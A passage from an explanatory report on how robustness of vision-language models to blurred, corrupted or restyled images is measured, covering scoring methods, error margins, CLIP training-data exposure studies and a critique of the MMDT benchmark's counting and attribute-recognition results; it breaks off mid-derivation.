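# Robustness of Vision-Language Models to Altered Images, with Counting and Attribute Recognition as Test Cases

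## How vision-language models are tested on altered images

A vision-language model takes an image and text, usually a question, and produces text in reply. Such models read documents, describe photographs to people who cannot see them, and answer questions about charts and medical scans. The images they receive in real use are often dark, tilted or out of focus, so researchers test their robustness, which is how well they maintain their accuracy when images change. A tester scores the model on questions with known answers about a set of images, alters the images by a fixed rule, asks the same questions again and compares the two scores. The score on the unaltered images is called the clean accuracy.

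How to interpret the comparison depends partly on how a model processes an image. For example, a photograph might show four red apples on a table, with a white cup to their left.

### From photograph to answer

Suppose the photograph measures 896 by 896 pixels and goes to a model in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family. The software first makes sure that the image divides evenly into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which at this size gives 56 rows of 56, or 3,136 patches. A patch-based vision encoder flattens each patch into a list of numbers, maps the list to a vector, and then refines all the vectors together, so that each also carries information about its surroundings (Vo, *From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). A small network, the projector, merges every two-by-two block of vectors into one visual token, a vector of the size the language model uses for words (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).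 That leaves 784 visual tokens, the figure *VTCBench* (2025) gives for an image of this size, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. An apple 200 pixels wide spans six or seven tokens in each direction, while an apple 25 pixels wide at the back of the room may share one with the tablecloth.

Shrinking an image tests models differently depending on how they handle image size. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) lists fixed input sizes of 448 pixels for InternVL3.5 and 896 pixels for Gemma 3. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), the Qwen series also began with a fixed size, but since Qwen2-VL the number of visual tokens has varied with the size of the image. Halving the width and height of the apple photograph reduces the number of visual tokens in Qwen3-VL from 784 to 196. A model with a fixed input size enlarges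 the smaller image and produces its usual number of tokens, with less detail in each.

The language model receives the visual tokens together with the question and writes its answer. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, put the whole chain into symbols, which in slightly simplified form read:

V = E(x), Z = g(V), p(a | x, q) = f(a | Z, q)

The encoder E turns the image x into vectors V, the projector g turns those into visual tokens Z, and the language model f assigns a probability to each possible answer a to the question q. In most current models, the visual tokens come before the question, and each position can use information only from earlier positions. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out that the visual tokens therefore hold the same information whatever the question is. For example, the model represents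 an image of apples identically whether the user then asks about their number or their colour.

The language model can also answer without an image, using the wording of the question and general knowledge. This is called its language prior. Lee and colleagues attached a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a very large text-only language model, and trained only the projector between them. On MMMU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with pictures, the system scored 56.8% with the pictures and 42.3% without them, while random guessing would score 12.2%. If an alteration made every picture useless, the score would therefore probably fall to about 42%, which is still well above chance.

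### Kinds of change

The general name for a mismatch between training and test data is distribution shift. Let x be the input (here an image with its question) and y the correct answer. There is a shift when p_train(x, y) ≠ p_test(x, y). The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides shifts by which part of the distribution moves. In covariate shift the inputs change while the relation between input and answer stays put:

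p_train(x) ≠ p_test(x), but p_train(y | x) = p_test(y | x)

A standard example of an altered image is a blurred photo of four apples. Such images may have been rare in training, but the correct count is still four. Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, as in a test where most answers are seven. Concept shift is a change in the correct answer to the same input.

The inequality between training and test distributions is hard to check for a model trained on the web. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, note that outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data and that its categories have no clear boundaries. The usual label for such test images, "out-of-distribution", is more often an assumption about a model than a finding.

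Alterations can be grouped by what they do to the image. A corruption, such as noise, blur or heavy compression, degrades the image without an attacker's involvement. The ImageNet-C test set collects such corruptions. A geometric change, such as rotation, shearing, cropping or mirroring, moves the pixels around. A style change keeps the objects and their arrangement but renders them differently, for example as a watercolour or a cartoon. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses separate image sets for style changes and corruptions.

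Tests of changed content use photographs that are technically fine but show an odd scene, such as apples in a bathtub or an apple carved into a swan. Lin and colleagues built a test of about 40,000 yes-or-no items from existing photographs. With the help of other models, they chose objects that have little to do with the rest of the scene or that appear in an unusual form. These photographs have no ordinary version, so the comparison is between two different sets of pictures, which may also differ in clutter, object size or anything else that makes a question hard.

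Benchmarks use these terms inconsistently. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) puts rotation and shear under "geometric", one of its nine categories of corruption, and *BRUCE* (2026) lists rotation and centre cropping alongside blur and low contrast. An average over "corruptions" may therefore include rotations, which turn the picture without damaging it.

### When the right answer changes too

A transformation is label-preserving if the original correct answer is still correct. Whether it is depends on the question as much as on the transformation, as in the apple example.

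| Change to the photograph | How many apples? | What colour are they? | On which side is the cup? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | four | red | left |
| Mild blur | four | red | left |
| Crop along the right edge | fewer, if an apple goes | red | left |
| Hue shift | four | another colour | left |
| Mirror flip | four | red | right |
| Redrawing in pencil | four | no colour remains | left |

Altering a training image can make its label or caption wrong, so some developers restrict the alterations they use. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) normally added random crops and flips when training its image classifiers, but left out crops for a counting task and flips for tasks about orientation and location. *Augment the Pairs* (2023) describes a rule that leaves colours unchanged if the caption names a colour and doesn't mirror the image if the caption contains "left" or "right". *RePercENT* (2026) keeps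 at least 95% of the picture in each crop and doesn't change hues.

A test must account for alterations that change the correct answer. If a benchmark crops one of four apples out of an image but keeps "four" as the answer, a model that correctly answers "three" is marked wrong. Sometimes the tester can correct the answer instead of avoiding the alteration. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026) uses changes whose effect on the answer is known in advance, so a fixed map converts the old answer to the new one. For a mirror flip, the map swaps "left" and "right" and leaves "four" unchanged.

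A severe alteration can remove the information needed to answer the question. Strong enough blur merges the four apples into one red smear. There are still four apples on the kitchen table, but nobody could count them from the picture, and it's doubtful whether a model should lose credit for getting the number wrong.

### Two ways to measure a drop

The absolute drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy on the altered images, in percentage points. The relative drop is the absolute drop divided by clean accuracy. The two measures can rank tasks differently. In an invented example, a model names colours correctly on 90% of clean photographs and 72% of blurred ones, and counts correctly on 50% and 36%. The absolute drop is larger for colour (18 points against 14), but the relative drop is larger for counting (28% against 20%).

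The absolute drop is the number of additional wrong answers per hundred questions. The relative drop is better for comparing tasks of unequal difficulty, but it assumes a floor of zero, and models can usually score well above that from the language prior alone. For example, Lee and colleagues tested GLM-5.3, a sister model that they equipped in the same way. It scored 62.89% on MMMU-Pro with pictures and 41.85% without, a gap of 21.04 points. Moderate noise and changes of brightness or saturation caused no clear overall loss. Severe noise lowered the score by 21.42 points, and a twelvefold increase in brightness lowered it by 17.48. They chose these severe settings on 180 questions and measured the loss on the other 1,550, which guards against picking a setting that looked bad by luck. The loss from severe noise is about as large as the gap between the scores with and without pictures, so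 the images appear to have stopped helping altogether, even though a relative drop of about a third sounds as if two thirds of the ability had survived.

### The same question before and after

Both kinds of drop compare average accuracy before and after the images are altered. Paired scoring compares the results for each item. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these results into five states for image classifiers, and the same states work for questions. An item can go from right to wrong (a harmful flip, with share h of all items), go from wrong to right (a correction, r), stay right (k), stay wrong with the same answer, or stay wrong with a different answer. Accuracy is h + k on the clean images and r + k on the altered ones, so the absolute drop is h − r. Because corrections offset harmful flips, a small drop may mean either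 that few items flipped or that many flipped in both directions.

A small change in accuracy often hides many changed answers in both directions. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) asked a small Qwen3-VL model multiple-choice questions about images they had shifted, rotated or otherwise altered. Shifting the image turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, a net loss of only 76 from 1,312 changes. Rotation turned 390 right answers wrong and 262 wrong answers right. Since shifting a picture sideways is unlikely to have helped the model with 618 questions, two options probably had nearly equal scores, and any small change to the image could switch the answer.

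Averages can hide still more when a tester tries many alterations per item. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) altered the image and the wording of the question, first separately and then together in 400 combinations. In one case, neither a slight blur nor a few garbled characters in the question changed the correct answer, "Black", but the two together changed it to "Brown". On questions they had answered correctly in the clean version and under all 40 single changes, two Qwen models failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests. These failures were spread so widely that the models failed at least one combined test on 26 to 29% of those questions.

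### Error margins

A test set is a sample of the possible questions, so a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formulas for this uncertainty. For an accuracy p on n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. At 50% accuracy, the interval extends nearly 10 points to either side on 100 questions, and a little over 2 points on the 1,730 questions of MMMU-Pro.

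Pairing usually narrows the margin of error on a drop, because an item that is easy before the change tends to be easy after it. With the shares h and r from above, Miller's paired formula becomes √(((h + r) − (h − r)²)/n). If a model gets 70 of 100 clean photographs right and 60 of the blurred ones, the drop is 10 points. With 15 harmful flips and 5 corrections, the margin is 8.5 points either way. With 28 harmful flips and 18 corrections, it is 13 points, so the true drop could be zero. Both cases produce the same two averages, so the averages alone are not enough to work out the margin.

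The same model may also give different answers to the same question on different runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that this prediction noise is typically larger than the noise from sampling questions in paired comparisons between models. In a test on altered images, some answers would therefore change for reasons other than the alteration. Repeating some items is a simple way to check for this. When Wan and Wang reran their recorded failures, about 90% failed again, while only 0.3 to 0.6% of comparable passes turned into failures.

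Two further problems particularly affect counting and attribute recognition, since those questions often form small subsets of a larger benchmark. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that each subtask needs its own margin and that the usual formula makes margins too narrow below a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which are more accurate on small samples. The other problem is clustering. Ten altered versions of the apple photograph are not independent, so a formula that treats them as ten separate photographs overstates the evidence. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error.

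### What a drop can mean

Suppose the drop in accuracy is real, and the model counts four apples in the clean photograph but three in the altered one. The visual evidence may be lost, either because blur merged two apples in the pixels or because the encoder no longer separates them. The evidence may have reached the language model, which then failed to use it. Or the test may be flawed, because a crop removed an apple or the official answer was already wrong. Accuracy alone cannot show which of these explains the drop.

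The official answers in these tests can be wrong. POPE, a popular test, asks whether a named object is in the picture. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) relabelled its 500 images and found that 9.3% of the questions with the official answer "yes" were labelled wrongly and another 13.8% were ambiguous. With the corrected labels, the model that had ranked first on average fell to tenth. A separate audit in *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) estimates that nearly one POPE question in ten has a wrong or ambiguous label. Wrong labels do extra harm in paired scoring. If the model is right about the clean picture and wrong about the altered one, a wrong label makes the scorer record the new error as a correction.

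Researchers have to examine a model's internal activations to tell whether visual evidence was lost or was present but unused. Veikherman and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect whether the activations contain a given object and its colour, material or shape. They estimate that the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Because a probe can miss evidence or pick up a spurious cue, they also derived lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. These bounds rest on an assumption about how the probe behaves when the object is highlighted or obscured. The errors occurred on ordinary photographs. The share of errors with lost evidence could well be higher on blurred photographs, since blur removes detail before the encoder receives the image.

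*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examines 83 cases in which a Qwen3-VL model's output hardly changed when the image was altered. Simple classifiers applied to the output of six models' vision encoders could still tell altered images from clean ones 72 to 79% of the time. The paper attributes the model's weak reaction to the path between encoder and answer. That is plausible, but detecting that an image has changed requires much less information than counting the apples in it, and an encoder could easily preserve enough for detection but not for counting.

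## Which distortions are new to a model trained on web images

Whether an altered image is out-of-distribution for a model depends on its training data. In 2019 most image classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, and a tester could assume that heavy blur or noise was largely new to them. Current vision-language models are trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images, many of them blurred, grainy or badly compressed. A good score on blurred photographs may therefore mean that a model handles unfamiliar images well, or only that its training data included similar blur.

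### ImageNet-C and its assumption

The standard test of the earlier period is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) describe in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They built it by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs: three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four kinds of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and changed brightness) and four digital effects (changed contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type has five severities, so every photograph has 75 altered versions. The usual summary score, mean corruption error, averages a model's errors across all types and severities, relative to the errors of an older network.

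Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how models handle novel corruptions, so they discouraged researchers from training on the 15 test corruptions, asked those who did to disclose it, and supplied four extra corruptions for tuning. Earlier work had found that a network fine-tuned on one kind of blur still failed on other kinds, so training on the test corruptions could raise a model's score without making it robust in general.

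But they also chose corruptions that are frequent in natural images. Such corruptions can be new to a model only if its training set is small or clean. That was more or less true of ImageNet, but it isn't true of a collection scraped from the web.

### The argument from exposure

Much of the dispute concerns CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and one for text. It is trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with short captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Some vision-language models, such as LLaVA, use CLIP's image encoder.

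CLIP does far better than ImageNet-trained classifiers on many altered test sets. One explanation is that it has already seen the test distribution. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Web training data contain many images with the same kind of change as the test images.
2. Web-trained models score much higher on those test images than models trained on ImageNet alone.
3. The familiar images cause the higher scores, so removing them from the training data would lower accuracy.
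4. Web training gives no comparable robustness to changes that the web data lack.

If all four hold, high scores on the older tests say little about how a model would handle a truly new distortion.

The evidence for premise 1 is good. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a public collection of web pictures with captions, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for near-duplicates of the drawings in the test set ImageNet-Sketch. The 400-million-image version of LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the drawings, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%.

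Their results also support premise 2. CLIP scored 50.2% on ImageNet-Sketch after training on half of LAION plus ImageNet. They estimate that an ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would score about 14%. Checking premise 3 is harder because it requires retraining CLIP on different data.

### Retraining CLIP without the familiar pictures

In the 2023 experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the web pictures in LAION that most resembled the test images, measuring similarity as the cosine between two pictures' CLIP vectors. For each test image, they found the closest picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture that was closer. The remaining web data were no more similar to the test set than ImageNet is.

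For ImageNet-Sketch, deleting the closest matches removed 8.3 million of 201 million pictures and lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other depictions, it removed 5.7 million pictures and lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. The closest matches therefore explain only about 5 of the 36 points by which CLIP leads on drawings. However, the experiment tests premise 3 only for near matches, since deleting drawings of dogs leaves drawings of cats in place. CLIP's lead might still come from training on drawings in general.

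Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) therefore tried to remove all drawings and paintings. They counted an image as natural if it kept fine texture, and as a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified. After labelling 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand, they trained classifiers to sort the rest, with thresholds strict enough for 98% precision. They obtained 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and left out a large ambiguous remainder. Using the same classifiers, they found that at least 6.4% of the images left after the 2023 deletions were renditions.

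They then trained CLIP from scratch on sets of 57 million images and evaluated it on the test sets after removing wrongly included pictures.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, its accuracy on them was less than half as high, while its accuracy on natural images was slightly higher. The relative gap was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images. The natural-only set also lacked ambiguous pictures, which could have explained the lower accuracy on renditions, but swapping in renditions without the ambiguous pictures restored that accuracy (last row of the table).

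Premise 3 is largely correct for drawings and paintings. The 17.8% may even be too high, because 98% precision means that about one picture in fifty, or over a million in total, could be something other than a natural image. Still, 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes, so CLIP does learn something about drawings from photographs.

The results of 2023 and 2024 fit together if CLIP can combine a style and an object that it has only seen separately. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this on smaller training sets whose contents they controlled. Their models had to recognise sketches of a fixed group of objects:

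- With almost only photographs in training, accuracy was 19.5%.
- Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised it to 30.1%.
- Adding sketches of unrelated objects as well raised it to 36.9%.
- With sketches of the tested objects themselves, it reached 44.3%.

Much of the benefit thus came from sketches of other things. Kempf and colleagues suggest this is why the 2023 deletions did so little damage, though they note that other factors could have contributed.

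Partial exposure doesn't always help. When the added sketches showed objects that were possible answers but weren't tested, accuracy was 28.1%, slightly worse than with no sketches at all. The model may have learned that every sketch shows one of the objects it had seen sketched. Rough doodles were harder still. One model recognised 50.7% of doodles of objects it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% of doodles of other objects. A second model, whose training captions didn't include the style's name, did no better (46.2% and 0.7%). In that model, doodles shared fewer of their most important neurons with other styles than those styles shared with each other.

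Two further studies link robustness to the training data, though less directly. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, compared 84 CLIP models on photographs with variations such as unusual poses, backgrounds and shapes. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pictures followed one trend, and models trained on OpenAI's own collection followed another. The trend therefore seems to depend on the source of the pictures rather than their number. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that CLIP, once fine-tuned on ImageNet, does worse on datasets that lie further from ImageNet, and describes this as consistent with exposure. This is weak evidence, because the fine-tuning may itself have weakened CLIP's performance on other styles.

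All the removal experiments concern the content and style of pictures. None of them removed blurred or noisy pictures from the training data, so premise 3 remains much less certain for the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

### Distortions designed to be absent from the web

Li and colleagues built a new test, LAION-C, rather than changing the training data. It uses six artificial distortions that they expected to be very rare online. This bears on premise 4, that web training does not prepare a model for changes it has never seen.

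The test set used 273 ImageNet validation photographs for each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and bottle, excluding photographs that fitted more than one class. Applying six distortions at five strengths each produced 131,040 images. The strengths were chosen so that accuracy would range from nearly perfect to chance, either for people or for a mid-sized classifier. The task was always to name the class of the main object, so random guessing would score 6.25%.

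The test covered 58 models, mostly image classifiers. Two vision-language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were tested on a subset of 48,000 images. Nineteen students also took the test in a darkened laboratory, completing 11,400 trials in total. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G is the classifier with the best overall score.

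| Distortion | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Best human | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: each tile becomes another photograph of similar colour | 48.8 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines: short bent strokes replace the picture | 53.6 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched: regions slide sideways and colour channels separate | 70.8 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
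| Luminance checkerboard: alternate squares turn lighter and darker | 97.2 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes: 150 to 1,000 shapes cover the picture | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers: 100 to 1,200 patches of other photographs cover it | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| All six | 67.5 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

A ResNet-50, an older type of network trained on ImageNet alone, averaged 19.9%. Both vision-language models beat the average person overall, and GPT-4o came close to the best human score. If the distortions really were new to these models, premise 4 is too strong.

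The comparison with people needs some care because each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best human" column combines different people. The classifiers had also learned from ImageNet's labels, while the students had only a short warm-up. Li and colleagues suspect that the models partly relied on the background. At the highest strength, stickers or shapes hide more than 90% of the object, but a model can still identify a boat from a patch of water, though the water would not help it count boats.

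It is also uncertain how new the distortions were. Li and colleagues found ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION, but the search they describe did not cover their own six distortions, and photo mosaics and glitch art are established genres online. They also computed the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the averages and spread of image features in two collections. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This supports the claim that LAION-C is further than ImageNet-C from typical web pictures, but a collection can be far from the average and still resemble many individual images among billions.

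Their remaining evidence is that models score lower on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. Difficulty is a poor measure of novelty, since a distortion can also be hard because it destroys the information needed to identify the object. To check for this, they fine-tuned a large CLIP-based classifier on more than 336,000 training photographs with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from about 57% to 88%. On the strongest vertical lines it rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so those images still contained enough information to identify the object, and the model had not learned to use it before fine-tuning. On the strongest mosaics it reached only 47.7%, so some of the information may well be lost in those images.

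The fine-tuning result is probably the best evidence on premise 4. A web-trained model scored far above chance on distortions that were presumably rare or absent in its training data, and fine-tuning on those distortions added about 30 points. Robustness carries over to new distortions, but a model does much better on distortions it has been trained on.

Whether a distortion is new to a model can also depend on the training method. EVA-G learned by filling in hidden parts of images, and Li and colleagues suggest that such training may explain why models do so well when shapes or stickers cover an object. If so, a search of the training images would miss this exposure, because the training procedure created the covered versions.

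### Rarity, difficulty and stages of training

Researchers still disagree about what should count as out-of-distribution for a web-trained model. In OODBench, the test of objects in odd scenes or unusual forms, Lin and colleagues argue that the term should depend on whether training has tied an object closely enough to its name, not on whether its category was absent from training. They use CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, as surrogates to select the test items for other models. An object counts as out-of-distribution if its name matches the image poorly, or if the name of something else matches better. Under this definition, an ordinary street photograph can qualify because it contains a barely noticeable bicycle.

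Most of the models Lin and colleagues tested were 20 to 30% less accurate on objects that both surrogates flagged than on ordinary ones. The researchers treat such a drop as evidence that the items are out-of-distribution for closed models, whose training data outsiders cannot inspect. It would then be circular to explain the drop by saying the items are out-of-distribution. Small or half-hidden objects would produce the same drop even if the training data contained millions of them.

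Familiar kinds of change can also remain difficult. In *VLM-RobustBench*, mild frosted-glass blur lowered recent vision-language models' scores by about 8 points, and some resampling and warping lowered them by up to 34. Frosted-glass blur and elastic warping both come from ImageNet-C but are probably much rarer online than JPEG compression, so the claim that "ImageNet-C is no longer out-of-distribution" may be true of only some of its corruptions.

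*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) applies 20 alterations, mostly in the style of ImageNet-C. It still describes them as simulating natural distribution shifts that leave the task intact, although one of them removes the image completely. These alterations can be used to test how a model handles bad input, but a low score is not evidence that the input was unfamiliar.

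*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a definition that takes account of the several stages in which developers train current models. An input x is out-of-distribution for stage k if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for example if

p_k(x) < τ_k

where p_k is the distribution of the data in stage k and τ_k is a chosen threshold. A blurred photograph of four apples might be unremarkable among the web pictures of the first stage, yet very unusual in a later stage that teaches the model to answer counting questions, if nearly all the images there are sharp. The same blurred photograph could then be familiar to the vision encoder and still be new as a counting problem. To find out, a tester would need the data from each stage, and developers of proprietary models often don't publish them.

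## The Multimodal DecodingTrust test of corrupted and restyled photographs

Testers who cannot inspect a model's training data often alter photographs and assume that the results will be unfamiliar to the model. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *MMDT*. Their benchmark, Multimodal DecodingTrust, tests models for safety, hallucination, fairness, privacy, resistance to adversarial inputs and robustness to out-of-distribution inputs. For the out-of-distribution test, they blurred or pixelated everyday photographs, made them grainy or turned them into paintings, then asked vision-language models questions about them. They concluded that counting and attribute recognition are particularly vulnerable, with drops of about 30% and 20%.

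The seven models in this part date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models have since replaced them, so the scores are out of date. The design is still interesting because the researchers used surrogate models to select hard questions, as Lin and colleagues later did for OODBench. Selecting questions this way can make a drop in scores look much larger than it would be on ordinary photographs.

### Four kinds of question

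The photographs come from the training images of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with captions and object outlines. Xu and colleagues describe a pool of 2,000 image-question pairs for each of four tasks.

| Task | Example | Source of the official answer |
|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | What is the surfboard leaning on? (a wheelbarrow) | Llama 3, a language model, working from the captions |
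| Counting | How many chairs, dining tables and refrigerators are there? (2, 1 and 1) | COCO's object outlines |
| Spatial reasoning | Where is the spoon in relation to the bowl? (left) | The positions of the outlines |
| Attribute recognition | What is the colour, shape or material of an object, or a person's emotion? | Llama 3, working from the captions |

For spatial questions, the model had to choose between left, right, above and below, and a program searched its reply for one of those words. For the other tasks, the model answered freely, and a small version of Llama 3 judged whether the reply matched a list of acceptable answers.

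The counting questions are harder than they look because each one asks for three numbers. In the hallucination part of the benchmark, the researchers gave partial credit for each correct number. For the corrupted photographs, they seem to have required all three. Every published counting score there corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 40, which partial credit would rarely produce. A model that gets each number right 76% of the time, independently of the others, gets all three right only 44% of the time, which is about GPT-4o's score on the unaltered photographs.

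This way of scoring also magnifies relative drops. If q is the accuracy for a single number, the accuracy for the whole question is roughly q³. When q falls by 10%, q³ falls by 27%. Comparing relative drops therefore favours tasks with a single answer over counting.

Some attribute questions ask about something that is not in the photograph. One published example asks what emotion a posing man would show if his snowboard suddenly started sliding downhill, and the accepted answers include "happy" and "delighted". A model has to guess the answer from general knowledge. Blurring the photograph removes little that would help with such a question, so a test with many of them would understate the damage to attribute recognition.

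Vision-language models are also often trained on COCO photographs, so some of the tested models had probably seen the originals with their captions. If so, part of a drop in performance might come from a model no longer recognising a particular photograph.

### Three corruptions and three painting styles

The corruptions come from ImageNet-C, at severity 3 of 5. Zoom blur imitates a camera moving towards the scene during the exposure, Gaussian noise adds random grain, and pixelation replaces small areas with uniform blocks. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can only hypothesise which alterations are unfamiliar to the models, because they lack access to some models' training data.

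The researchers created the painting styles with InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits a picture according to a written instruction. They told it to turn each photograph into a Van Gogh, an oil painting or a watercolour.

Corrupting a photograph is less likely to change the correct answer than restyling it. Pixelation may make a chair impossible to recognise, but it doesn't add or remove chairs. An image-editing model generates a new picture, in which two chairs may merge or a brown table may turn blue. The introduction to *MMDT* mentions manual verification in general terms, and the researchers describe reviewing each misleading question in the hallucination part by hand. However, they don't describe checking that the official answers were still correct for the paintings, so it is an assumption that the painting styles left those answers unchanged.

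### How the researchers chose the questions

Xu and colleagues used three older open models as surrogates: InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL and a version of LLaVA built on the Mistral language model. They ran the surrogates on the original and altered photographs and kept questions that the surrogates answered correctly for the original and incorrectly for the altered version. They then reduced the collection to 960 pairs, 240 for each task, with an average of 40 for each combination of task and transformation.

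Each transformation has its own set of questions, so accuracy on the original photographs is measured separately for each one. GPT-4o, for example, averaged 67.5% on the originals of the zoom-blurred photographs but 59.4% on the originals of the pixelated ones. The sets for corrupted photographs have 40 questions each. Judging by the published percentages, the counting sets for photographs restyled as paintings have 48 questions for Van Gogh, 42 for oil painting and 30 for watercolour.

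### The reported drops

The table gives accuracy on the original and corrupted photographs in per cent, averaged over the three corruptions, for two of OpenAI's models.

| Task | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, corrupted | Drop | GPT-4V, original | GPT-4V, corrupted | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 80.00 | 69.17 | 10.8 points (14%) | 79.17 | 58.33 | 20.8 points (26%) |
| Counting | 44.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 points (49%) | 18.33 | 5.00 | 13.3 points (73%) |
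| Spatial reasoning | 61.67 | 54.17 | 7.5 points (12%) | 38.33 | 23.33 | 15.0 points (39%) |
| Attribute recognition | 64.17 | 56.67 | 7.5 points (12%) | 67.50 | 50.00 | 17.5 points (26%) |

GPT-4o's accuracy falls most on counting, in both absolute and relative terms. GPT-4V's largest relative drop is also on counting, but this is its smallest absolute drop because it answered few counting questions correctly to begin with. Its largest absolute drop is on object recognition.

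In their headline result, Xu and colleagues report that the performance of GPT-4o, the best model overall, fell by about 16% in relative terms. Its accuracy, averaged over tasks and over both corruptions and paintings, fell from 61.5% to 51.7%, an absolute drop of about 10 points. CogVLM, an open model, had almost the same accuracy on the altered pictures (51.3%), but its relative drop was only about 7.5% because it started lower.

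Averaging the published scores of all seven models gives a broader picture of the tasks.

| Task | Drop on corrupted photographs | Drop on paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 16.3 points (22%) | 12.4 points (18%) |
| Counting | 14.5 points (45%) | 7.8 points (24%) |
| Spatial reasoning | 9.9 points (20%) | 1.5 points (3%) |
| Attribute recognition | 12.4 points (20%) | 15.0 points (22%) |

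Counting shows an unusually large drop on corrupted photographs, at least in relative terms. The relative drop for attribute recognition is about the same as those for spatial reasoning and object recognition, and its absolute drop is smaller than the one for object recognition. On photographs restyled as paintings, attribute recognition loses the most points, and Van Gogh is the hardest style, but repainting can change an object's colour and therefore the correct answer. The claim that attribute recognition is especially vulnerable thus depends largely on the paintings, where the official answers are least reliable.

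The corruptions also differed widely in their effects, which the average over them does not show. Gaussian noise left GPT-4o's average accuracy unchanged at 60.6%. The model's whole drop came from zoom blur (21 points) and pixelation (14 points). Under zoom blur it answered only 5 of 40 counting questions correctly, compared with 19 for the original photographs.

### How choosing failures can create a drop

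Suppose a surrogate answers 1,600 spatial questions by picking one of the four directions at random, and picks again when it receives the altered photographs. It gets about 400 right for the originals, and about 300 of those wrong for the altered versions. A tester who keeps these 300 questions will find that the surrogate's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, although its answers had nothing to do with the pictures. If it guesses again on the same 300 questions, it scores about 25% on both versions.

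A second model that guesses independently would also score 25% on both versions. It shows the artificial drop only if it tends to make the same guesses as the surrogate. Suppose it matches the surrogate's answer on 30% of the pictures and guesses independently on the rest. On the chosen questions, it then scores 47.5% for the originals and 17.5% for the altered photographs, a drop of 30 points even though the alteration affected neither model.

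In symbols, let S be 1 if the surrogate is right about the original and 0 if it is wrong, and let S′ be the same for the altered version. Let T and T′ be the corresponding values for the tested model. If a single surrogate chooses the questions, the drop on them is
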